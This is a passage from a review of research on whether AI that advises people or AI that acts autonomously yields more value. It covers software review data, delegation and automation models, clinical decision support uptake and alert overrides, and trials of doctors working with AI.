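The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less when they did review. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment.

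This is close to what Gwern predicted. Faster writing made human review the slowest step, and the company reduced the review instead of slowing the writing. Employees at Anthropic also no longer read everything their agents produced. People were still involved, though, and changes written with AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

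This does not seem to have caused obvious mistakes at the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and his colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure of error, because developers won't reverse a security flaw they haven't noticed. The company knows how much reviewing time it saved, but it may take years to learn the full extent of the harm from errors.

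The insurance example leaves out the price of the software. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is cheap compared with an engineer's time, but it would more than double the cost of the agent in the $300 example.

Accepted code changes are still only a step toward finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from the first lines to a release, the finished version that users can install. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

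Their data also allow a rough comparison between advice and delegation. Autocomplete, an advisory tool that suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of lines written by 228% and releases by 10%. Agents that edit the files themselves while the developer watches raised lines by 741% and releases by 20%. The agents' effect was more than three times as large on lines of code but only twice as large on releases. Some of that advantage must come from better models, because the agents arrived later.

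Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. How much the gain shrinks depends on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of that effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when output and effort must be combined in fixed proportions and above one when either can largely replace the other. The estimate here is low, at 0.25, which means extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

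Suppose that 1% more code normally raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. With a value of 0.25, their formula implies that an unlimited supply of free code would raise that output by only about 26% if human effort at that stage stayed the same.

Customers' limited time may also be a constraint that no firm can automate away. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in several large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. Either the extra applications were not very good, or customers had no more time to try them.

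### Checking once instead of at every step

A firm can also save on checking by doing it less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps, in which AI can pass its work directly from one step to the next, forming a chain. In the paper's example, a data scientist has AI find the data, run the analysis and draft a report, then checks only the report. Adding a step to the chain doesn't add another check, but it makes it more likely that something goes wrong.

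Suppose there are five steps, each check costs $1, and a failed check means doing the work again. If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, checking every step costs $5.26 on average. The AI completes the whole chain correctly 77% of the time, so checking only at the end costs $1.29. If it gets each step right only 60% of the time, the whole chain works 8% of the time, and a single check at the end costs nearly $13 on average, compared with $8.33 for checking every step. The two methods break even when the AI is right about 67% of the time at each step. (This assumes that the check catches every failure and that the AI's attempts cost nothing.)

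A modest improvement in reliability can suddenly make a long stretch of work worth delegating. It can even make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, because handing the work back to the person partway through would add another check.

Advisory tools can have some of this saving. A tool that finds the data, analyzes it and drafts a recommendation completes three steps in a row and still leaves the decision to a person. It loses the saving only when a middle step is an action, such as sending a message or ordering a part, because the work must then wait for a person.

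Indirect evidence fits this account. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* combines lists of the tasks in each occupation with Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, AI did fewer of those tasks when they were scattered through the workflow. For example, preparing a lecture is mostly one block of work that AI could do, while tutoring mixes such work with constant back-and-forth with a student. However, a language model determined the order of the tasks, so it may not match how people work.

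### What people do with the time they save

In the insurance example, the firm no longer pays for the clerk's time once an agent takes over, but a firm may instead keep the clerk and use the time for something else. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies this possibility. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used it in 1993 for production in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product, so the qualities of the tasks are multiplied rather than added.

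If a worker does each of a job's five tasks at 90% of perfect quality, and the quality of the whole job is the product of the five, the result is 59%. If a machine then takes over one task and does it at 85%, and the worker uses the spare time to raise the other four to 93%, the result improves to 64%. The firm is better off with the machine even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did.

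Delegating some tasks can free a person's attention for others, which Gans calls the focus mechanism in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. For example, a lawyer who no longer has to review documents can take more care over strategy. With advice on every document, the lawyer would still have to review them all and would have to read the advice as well. This favors delegating some tasks completely and keeping others completely. Claude Code users already do something similar when they make most of the planning decisions and let it choose which files to change.

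Automating one task changes what a firm gains by automating the others, so Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles, even if the machines improve gradually. Sales would then be a poor guide to what buyers will do next. A firm might buy only advisory tools for years because no single agent is worth adopting on its own, then delegate half a department's work at once.

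The same model gives a reason to expect people to stay. When machines do the other tasks well, the product is worth more, so doing the remaining human task well adds more value and the worker who does it can earn more. Gans cautions that the effect on wages is harder to predict if the firm could credibly automate that task too.

### Who gains from AI that only advises

People in the same firm can have opposite interests in whether it chooses autonomous or non-autonomous AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which people who know less do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to people who know more, whose time is scarce. Both kinds of AI can help with the hard problems, but only autonomous AI can do the routine work.

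The least knowledgeable people benefit more from non-autonomous AI than from autonomous AI, because it gives them cheap expert help without competing with them for routine work. The most knowledgeable people benefit more from autonomous AI, because they can direct large numbers of AI workers and spend their own time on the hardest problems, whereas an AI that only advises competes with them as an adviser. In a law firm, junior staff would therefore gain more from an advisory tool, while the senior partners, who usually decide what to buy, would gain more from an agent.

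Total output is higher with autonomous AI because non-autonomous AI is useful only when there is a person to advise. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time, so in the advice-only economy some computing power sits idle and the price of using it falls to zero. This is discouraging for sellers of machine advice, but it depends on competition between suppliers who all offer equally knowledgeable AI. A product like OpenEvidence has a brand and a large body of medical references that a rival cannot simply rent.

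The result on output is less informative than it looks. Autonomous AI in this model can do everything non-autonomous AI can, and more, so it would be surprising if removing one of its uses raised output. If the AI fails to solve a problem, the firm produces nothing from that problem, but the AI can't wipe a database or pay the wrong person. The model therefore includes lost work but nothing like the $3,000 mistakes in the insurance example, which were the only reason to prefer advice.

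### RAND's estimate for the whole economy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organization RAND, simulated two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, while in "Agent World" it can replace them completely and make more copies of itself. Across 1,000 runs with different assumptions, Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its gross domestic product (GDP) in 2045 was on average about 3.6 times as large.

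A few runs with explosive growth raise those averages substantially. The median difference in growth was 2.6 percentage points. Compounded over twenty years, the median growth rates would still make Agent World about 1.7 times as large as Tool World.

Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. In Tool World, only people produce goods and services. AI can make human researchers between 10% and 90% more productive, and everyone else benefits only when the extra research improves technology. The model doesn't directly account for a tool that lets every insurance clerk settle twice as many claims. Human population growth therefore limits Tool World, which grows only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than an economy without AI. In Agent World, each agent does the work of one to ten people, and the number of agents grows with the supply of computers. Sytsma acknowledges that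 these definitions explain much of the gap and calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising".

The model also assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, and that the economy adjusts to them without unemployment or political resistance. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefit, to be compared with risks the model leaves out. By this estimate, Tool World would need safety or other advantages worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP to make up for the output it loses by 2045. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the risk is human extinction. But a company deciding what to buy would keep most of the savings from its own agents, and would get only a tiny share of the added safety if it chose tools instead.

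The growth figures may depend most on the assumption that agents are perfect substitutes for human workers. The software data are evidence against this, with an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage. Sytsma notes that if people and AI are complements, growth in Agent World would probably be much lower, because the size of the human workforce would also limit it.

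## How often clinicians use and follow decision aids

The 34% uptake rate in the insurance example comes from medicine, where researchers have tested computer advice on working doctors since the early 1970s. Hospitals now call this software clinical decision support. It gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient, which they can usually ignore and do ignore most of the time.

### Three early programs

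Surgeons often have to decide quickly whether a patient with sudden abdominal pain needs an operation. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared doctors' diagnoses of 304 such patients at a hospital in Leeds with those of a program that calculated the most probable cause from each patient's symptoms. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%.

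The doctors improved too. In a follow-up report, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks wrote that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, then rose back toward the old level after it closed in August 1972. They thought doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from having to describe each patient precisely enough for a computer. If so, part of the benefit came from the work of consulting the program, which buyers of an agent pay to avoid.

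Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, then compared results before and after eight centers introduced the program, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Correct initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the rate of operations that found nothing to treat fell by almost half. They estimated that the whole National Health Service could save resources worth more than £20 million a year. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effect from that of other changes, including any extra care doctors took over their notes. Still, few advisory tools have had better results, but this one never became a normal part of surgical practice.

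Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to identify serious bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 test on ten meningitis cases, outside experts found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. It ran on a research computer, and users had to type answers to a long series of questions for each consultation.

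INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was more ambitious because it covered all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student, describes a consultation in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010). The doctor translated the case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, typed in the findings that applied, and watched as the program slowly worked toward a diagnosis. This usually took 60 to 90 minutes. Only people with an account on a grant-funded computer at Stanford could run a case.

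By 1990 Miller had given up on this design, in which the doctor enters all the information about a case and waits for a diagnosis, like a visitor consulting the oracle at Delphi. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that the design was one reason doctors had not taken up diagnostic programs. Miller later explained that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case gets difficult. They usually have some idea of what is wrong and want help with part of the problem.

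INTERNIST-1's successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a personal computer and returned results in seconds to a few minutes. A doctor could look up the most common signs of a rare disease, enter a few symptoms to get a ranked list of explanations, or propose a diagnosis and see which findings supported it and which were missing. Miller and his colleagues had responded to low use by having the program do less of the diagnostic work, which suggests that doctors were not waiting for more automation.

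QMR did not last as a product either. A company began selling it in 1990, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation bought that company a year or two later. Miller suspects that sales faltered because customers got too little training. At medical meetings, capable doctors could not use QMR productively after an hour's lecture. They needed an experienced user to sit with them while they tried it on problems of their own.

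*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an essay in the New England Journal of Medicine, reported that few, if any, programs were then active as consultants to physicians. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, agreed that no single diagnostic system was widely used, but thought it misleading to dismiss the field for that reason, because various diagnostic programs, many of them simple, had spread everywhere.

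### How often clinicians use modern systems

Modern systems have removed much of the typing by reading the patient's electronic record. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) pooled 55 trials with 373,608 patients and 3,607 clinicians. In 47 trials, the advice appeared inside software the clinicians already had. Average uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%).

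Kouri and colleagues included only systems that clinicians were free to ignore. The trials counted uptake in three ways.

| What the trial counted | Average uptake | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single events, such as alerts that got a response | 26.1% | 8.2% to 58.3% |
| Patients or visits for which clinicians used the system | 32.9% | 22.7% to 45.1% |
| Clinicians who used the system at least once | 65.6% | 43.6% to 82.4% |

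Uptake measured per clinician is higher because it includes clinicians who tried the system once and never used it again. About a third of clinicians never tried it.

Uptake includes cases where a doctor opens a dosing calculator and disregards the answer, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians follow the advice. It also doesn't account for whether they needed the advice. A specialist who has treated the same condition for twenty years may have good reason to skip the guidance for most patients, and each skipped case lowers uptake.

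Uptake varied enormously between trials. I², the share of the variation between studies that goes beyond chance, was 99.9%. The confidence interval therefore describes the average across trials, and a hospital can't use it to predict uptake of a particular system. In the earlier example, the insurer's clerks had to use the advice in about 54% of cases before it became cheaper than the agent. Many tools won't reach that level, though some will.

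Kouri and colleagues found 443 otherwise eligible trials, but only 12.4% reported uptake. A 2011 reporting guideline that included uptake made no detectable difference. Kouri and colleagues suspect that true uptake is even lower than the published figures, since researchers are more likely to report high uptake. The bias could also run the other way, because a team whose system had no effect has a reason to check how often clinicians used it. Too few trials reported uptake to be confident about the direction of the bias.

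Of 52 features that might affect uptake, two predicted it in the final analysis. Clinicians used a system more when its developers had formally checked that the patient data it needed were available and of good quality. They also used it more when the project had dealt with other obstacles to the intended change, such as the price of a drug. A reminder to prescribe a drug is easy to ignore if the patient can't afford it.

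The estimates imply that checking the data multiplies the odds of use by about 3.4, enough to raise uptake from 34% to over 60%. But the plausible range is very wide, from 1.3 to 8.9, and teams that check their data may be more careful in other ways. Kouri and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and only seven of its 58 systems had dealt with other obstacles. Neither feature concerns the content of the advice or the design of the software, which may be the most interesting result, although later research gives more reason to think that design matters.

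### How the obstacles change over the years

Clinicians might make little use of decision aids only because the systems are unfamiliar. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*. They sorted 67 papers from hospitals by how long the system had been running, from its first days to 18 years.

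In the first six months, clinicians complained that they couldn't see how the system reached its advice, that they had too little help using it, and that it slowed them down. By the end of the first year they were better at using it but had also begun to notice faults in the data behind the recommendations, delays in care, and new errors that the system caused. After two to five years, they often weighed the advice against their own judgment and rejected it when the two disagreed. After five years, they had developed workarounds for the system's limitations.

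As clinicians get used to a decision aid, some problems go away and they discover others. Soon after installation, they complained that the aid fit poorly into their working routine, and they still complained about this years later. Hospitals also keep changing the software around the aid. These changes disrupted its advice in two cases, once after a year and once after more than five years.

There is little evidence on later years. Almost half of the results came from the first six months, and most studies assessed a system only once, so the comparison is mostly between different systems at different ages. The systems still running after five years are also those that were not scrapped, so the late results probably make decision support look better than it is.

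### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Unlike a tool that a doctor must remember to open, a warning that interrupts the doctor requires a response. Doctors usually dismiss these warnings. *Barriers and enablers to implementing and using clinical decision support systems* (Chen, O'Bryan and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts.

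*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a year of warnings about potentially harmful drug interactions at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92% of the 7,098 alerts they saw.

That figure is less alarming given the reasons doctors chose from the hospital's menu. They selected "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of overrides and promised to adjust the dose as recommended for another 27%, so in 60% of overrides they claimed to be taking at least some of the advice while going ahead with the prescription. For a further 26%, they said the patient had already tolerated the combination. Alanazi and colleagues did not check whether the doctors did the monitoring or whether any patients came to harm, so the true share of sensible overrides could be much higher or lower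 than these answers suggest.

Clinicians follow drug allergy alerts even less often. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio's *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports 101,492 such alerts in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, about 11 for each patient who had any. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug was the one listed in the patient's allergy record in fewer than one in ten alerts. The rest concerned related drugs, some only loosely related. In 70% of alerts the patient had already received the prescribed drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

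Most of these overrides were probably right, but prescribers had also largely stopped distinguishing between alerts. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for milder reactions and 98.5% of alerts for potentially life-threatening ones. Physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often knew when a false alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default, to get past it.

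This habit, known as alert fatigue, is easy to acquire because dangerous prescriptions are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous. A warning system catches 90 of them but also flags one in ten of the 9,900 safe ones. Doctors then see 1,080 warnings, of which 990 are false, and a doctor who dismisses every one without reading it will be right 92% of the time. Dismissing a warning lets the order go through immediately, while harm from a wrong dismissal is rare and comes later, and a different doctor may see it.

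A physician interviewed for *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?* (Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2017) said that if five alerts appear each time and "four and a half are useless, you start ignoring them".

Dismissing warnings by habit is still hard to defend, even if doing so is right 92% of the time. If a warning takes 20 seconds to read, a doctor in this example would find one dangerous prescription for every four minutes of reading, which is time well spent when the danger is serious. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug. They estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts by checking what patients had already tolerated. That seems a sensible place to start, though nobody knows whether doctors who have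 spent years dismissing warnings would start reading the rest.

### What the advice achieves

Clinical decision support changes what clinicians do, but not by much. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. The systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care, such as a vaccination or a test, by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care without the system, so the system would raise the figure to about 45%.

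A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and the largest gain was 62 points. Effects were larger in pediatric trials and in trials where clinicians had followed the recommendation least to begin with, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation between trials. Kwan and colleagues conclude that getting a worthwhile improvement is still largely a matter of trial and error. Only 19 of the 129 trials in their review mentioned alert fatigue in their design.

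Effects on patients' health were smaller still. In the 30 trials with a yes-or-no clinical outcome, such as reaching a target blood pressure or avoiding a blood clot, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. In trials that recorded blood pressure itself, one of the two standard readings typically fell by one unit and the other rose by one.

These averages cover all patients in the trials, whether or not anyone looked at the advice. If clinicians used the systems about 34% of the time, and patients gained nothing when they didn't, the gain when they did would be about 17 points for recommended care and 0.9 points for clinical results. This calculation is rough because Kwan and Kouri studied different sets of trials, but it suggests that non-use could account for much of the weak effect on doctors' behavior, while the weak effect on health needs another explanation. One likely reason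 is that a patient who is prescribed a drug still has to take it and respond to it.

The exceptions fit this explanation. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management* (Sahota, Lloyd and colleagues, 2011) found that these systems improved what clinicians did in 22 of 35 trials, but improved patients' outcomes in only 3 of 20. The systems in those three trials all gave advice about doses, where a better dose can affect the patient within hours. Liberati and colleagues cite a more favorable review, which suggests that decision support may reduce illness by 10% to 20%, though they add that evidence of clinical benefit is still limited.

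### Does low uptake show a demand for agents?

Doctors ignore about two thirds of the advice available to them, but this doesn't test Gwern's claim that users prefer agents, because nobody had offered to do the job for them. The trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled compared advice with usual care, and the override studies recorded only whether doctors accepted or dismissed a warning. Doctors who dismissed a warning chose to go on doing the job themselves.

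An agent also wouldn't always solve the problem that led doctors to ignore the advice. If advice is bad, people have a reason to want better advice and an even stronger reason not to let a machine act on it. Suppose the hospital in Alabama had replaced its allergy warnings with an agent that followed the same rules and cancelled the prescriptions. In 70% of cases, the agent would have withheld a drug that the patient had already taken, which prescribers prevented by overriding the warnings. A better agent would check the patient's history first, but an advisory tool that made the same check would also send far fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in advice on chronic diseases, which clinicians often thought too simple for patients with several conditions.

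Some clinicians resist any machine that takes part in the decision. Liberati and colleagues interviewed 30 doctors, nurses, managers and computer staff at four Italian hospitals. Some physicians feared that decision support would reduce their professional autonomy, or that departing from its advice would count against them in court. One called it humiliating to think that a computer could replace doctors. Doctors with these worries would presumably object more strongly to an agent. But the fears may fade with use, since the physicians quoted on them worked at a hospital that did not yet have such a system, while those at hospitals with one talked more about irrelevant alerts and clumsy software.

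Lack of time is the explanation most favorable to Gwern. A doctor who agrees with a recommendation but is too busy to read it, or to enter the order, might be glad if the machine acted instead. INTERNIST-1 took over an hour per case, and time pressure comes up throughout the studies Newton and colleagues reviewed. Kwan and colleagues found larger effects when clinicians could carry out the recommended action from within the system. This is some evidence that the work of acting on advice deters people, although a shorter form might remove as much of that work as an agent would.

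Low uptake is also weak evidence of what buyers want. Fewer than 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records in 2008. By 2015, 75% of hospitals had at least a basic system, helped by federal subsidies. Hospitals kept installing software that produced warnings, even as their doctors kept dismissing them. QMR is more worrying for anyone who hopes to sell advice, because it was made for doctors' own use and its sales still faltered.

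The trials show that a buyer can't judge an advisory tool by its accuracy. The Leeds program was more accurate than senior doctors, but surgeons did not adopt it widely. With a typical modern system, about 58 more patients in every thousand get the recommended care, and about three more reach the clinical target. More than half of patients still don't get the care. An agent could have an advantage with this group, provided the recommendation is right for nearly all of them.

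Vaccination comes close to meeting that condition. In 2004, Paul Dexter and colleagues published a trial at an Indianapolis hospital in which a computer reminded doctors to order vaccines for some patients and ordered them itself for others, allowing a nurse to give the vaccine without a doctor's approval. Among eligible patients, 42% received a flu vaccine when the computer ordered it, compared with 30% when it reminded the doctor. For the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia, the figures were 51% and 31%. Automatic orders led to more vaccinations than reminders did, but a nurse still had to give the injection and the patient still had to agree to it, and more than half of the eligible patients in the automatic group did not get a flu vaccine.

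## Whether a person with an adviser outperforms the machine alone

The argument for advice in the insurance example assumed that a clerk who always used the tool would get fewer claims wrong than the agent. Experiments mostly find that people make better decisions with advice than without it, but that they still do worse than the machine alone if the machine is better than the unaided person.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

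People sometimes reject good advice from algorithms, a tendency that the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. Participants in their experiments could tie a cash bonus to either a person's or a statistical model's forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it usually beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. But in experiments that Jennifer Logg and colleagues published in 2019, ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

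Automation bias is the opposite mistake of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

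If the entire drop came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Few doctors would keep using a model that was wrong half the time, so the trial is better evidence of how doctors react to a bad answer than of how much harm such answers do in practice.

The same people make both mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI tool's answer with its sources and could change their own. The published totals imply the following counts.

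| First answers | Cases | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, tool right | 473 | 467 |
| Doctor wrong, tool right | 171 | 110 |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The doctors alone were right in 521 cases (70.8%), and with the tool they were right in 608 (82.6%). But the tool alone was right in 644 (87.5%). Doctors using the tool avoided 31 of its errors but gave wrong answers in 67 cases where it was right.

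A person improves on the machine only by correcting more of its errors than they introduce. These doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they corrected 34% of the tool's wrong answers and changed only 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. But the tool gave seven right answers for every wrong one, so to break even the doctors needed the first rate to be seven times the second, and it was only about three times.

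If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, a person improves on it only if the rate at which they correct its wrong answers is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate at which they replace its right answers with wrong ones. That ratio is 9 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. As the machine improves, it therefore becomes harder for the person to add anything, even if their judgment stays as good as it was.

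Checking the tool's sources helped the doctors, but it also misled them. When the tool was wrong, the doctors gave up their own correct answer in 2 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported its answer, compared with 15 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

### Formulas, experts and hiring managers

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of questions such as which students would succeed and which parolees would reoffend. In nearly all of them, a simple statistical rule predicted at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies,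 and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though the interview should have given them extra information.

These studies mostly compare a person with a formula, so they don't show what happens when the person sees the formula's answer before deciding, but hiring records do. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms filling a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Half the workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed.

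Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations where managers overruled it at an average rate, but by only about 9% where they overruled it one standard deviation more often.

A manager who prefers a yellow applicant to a green one may have noticed something in the interview that the test missed. If so, the yellow applicant should stay in the job longer. Hoffman and colleagues checked this in cases where a firm hired the passed-over applicant in a later month. The passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them and about 14% longer than the red ones, though the 4% estimate is too noisy to rely on. Workers hired against the test's recommendation were no more productive per hour either.

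The records do not include job offers, so a manager may have hired a yellow applicant only because the green ones had turned the job down. The result still held among groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs. It suggests that managers should have overruled the test less often, but it does not show that they should never have overruled it.

### Radiologists with an AI's prediction

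In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the pooled opinion of five senior radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

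Seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They did better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out. Seeing the patient's clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the senior radiologists' verdict.

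Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, much as people with algorithm aversion do. They also treated the estimate as independent evidence, even though both it and their own reading came partly from the same image. A faint shadow that worries a radiologist may also have raised the AI's estimate, so a radiologist who takes the estimate as confirmation counts the shadow twice. A decision-maker who combined the two correctly would have been more accurate than 86% of the participants and slightly more accurate than the AI alone.

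### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

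People working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, still below the AI. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone, and with the AI's help they reached 90%. To beat the AI, people had to be equally selective on both tasks about when to follow its advice, and they managed this only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

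The comparison is slightly unfair to human-AI combinations because the better partner is chosen after the results are known, which favors whichever one was lucky, especially in small experiments. This could explain some of the average shortfall, but hardly the large difference between tasks on which people outperformed AI and tasks on which AI outperformed people.

The studies in that review mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and experiments that test the AI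 alone may differ from the rest. Still, there is no sign that generative AI has closed the gap.

### Doctors with older and newer models

The early trials with doctors used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In the best known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without the model. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in a later trial of 92 physicians, GPT-4 improved treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

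*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer collaboration with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customized GPT system each made a diagnosis, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The AI alone scored somewhat higher than clinicians working with it, though the difference could have been due to chance.

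*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with GPT-5 in which 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, completed 556 evaluations of complex written cases. Accuracy was the share of evaluations in which the participant's top three diagnoses included the right one. When GPT-5 was right and the participant was wrong, the participant corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. Nearly all of the lost accuracy therefore came from rejecting good advice, whereas the trial in Pakistan had shown how much damage accepting bad advice can do.

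*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the same pathologists worked both with and without a specialized AI. Of 5,264 assisted readings, 477 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings and the pathologists were wrong in 460, so the pathologists made at least 340 errors when the AI had shown them the right answer.

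| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
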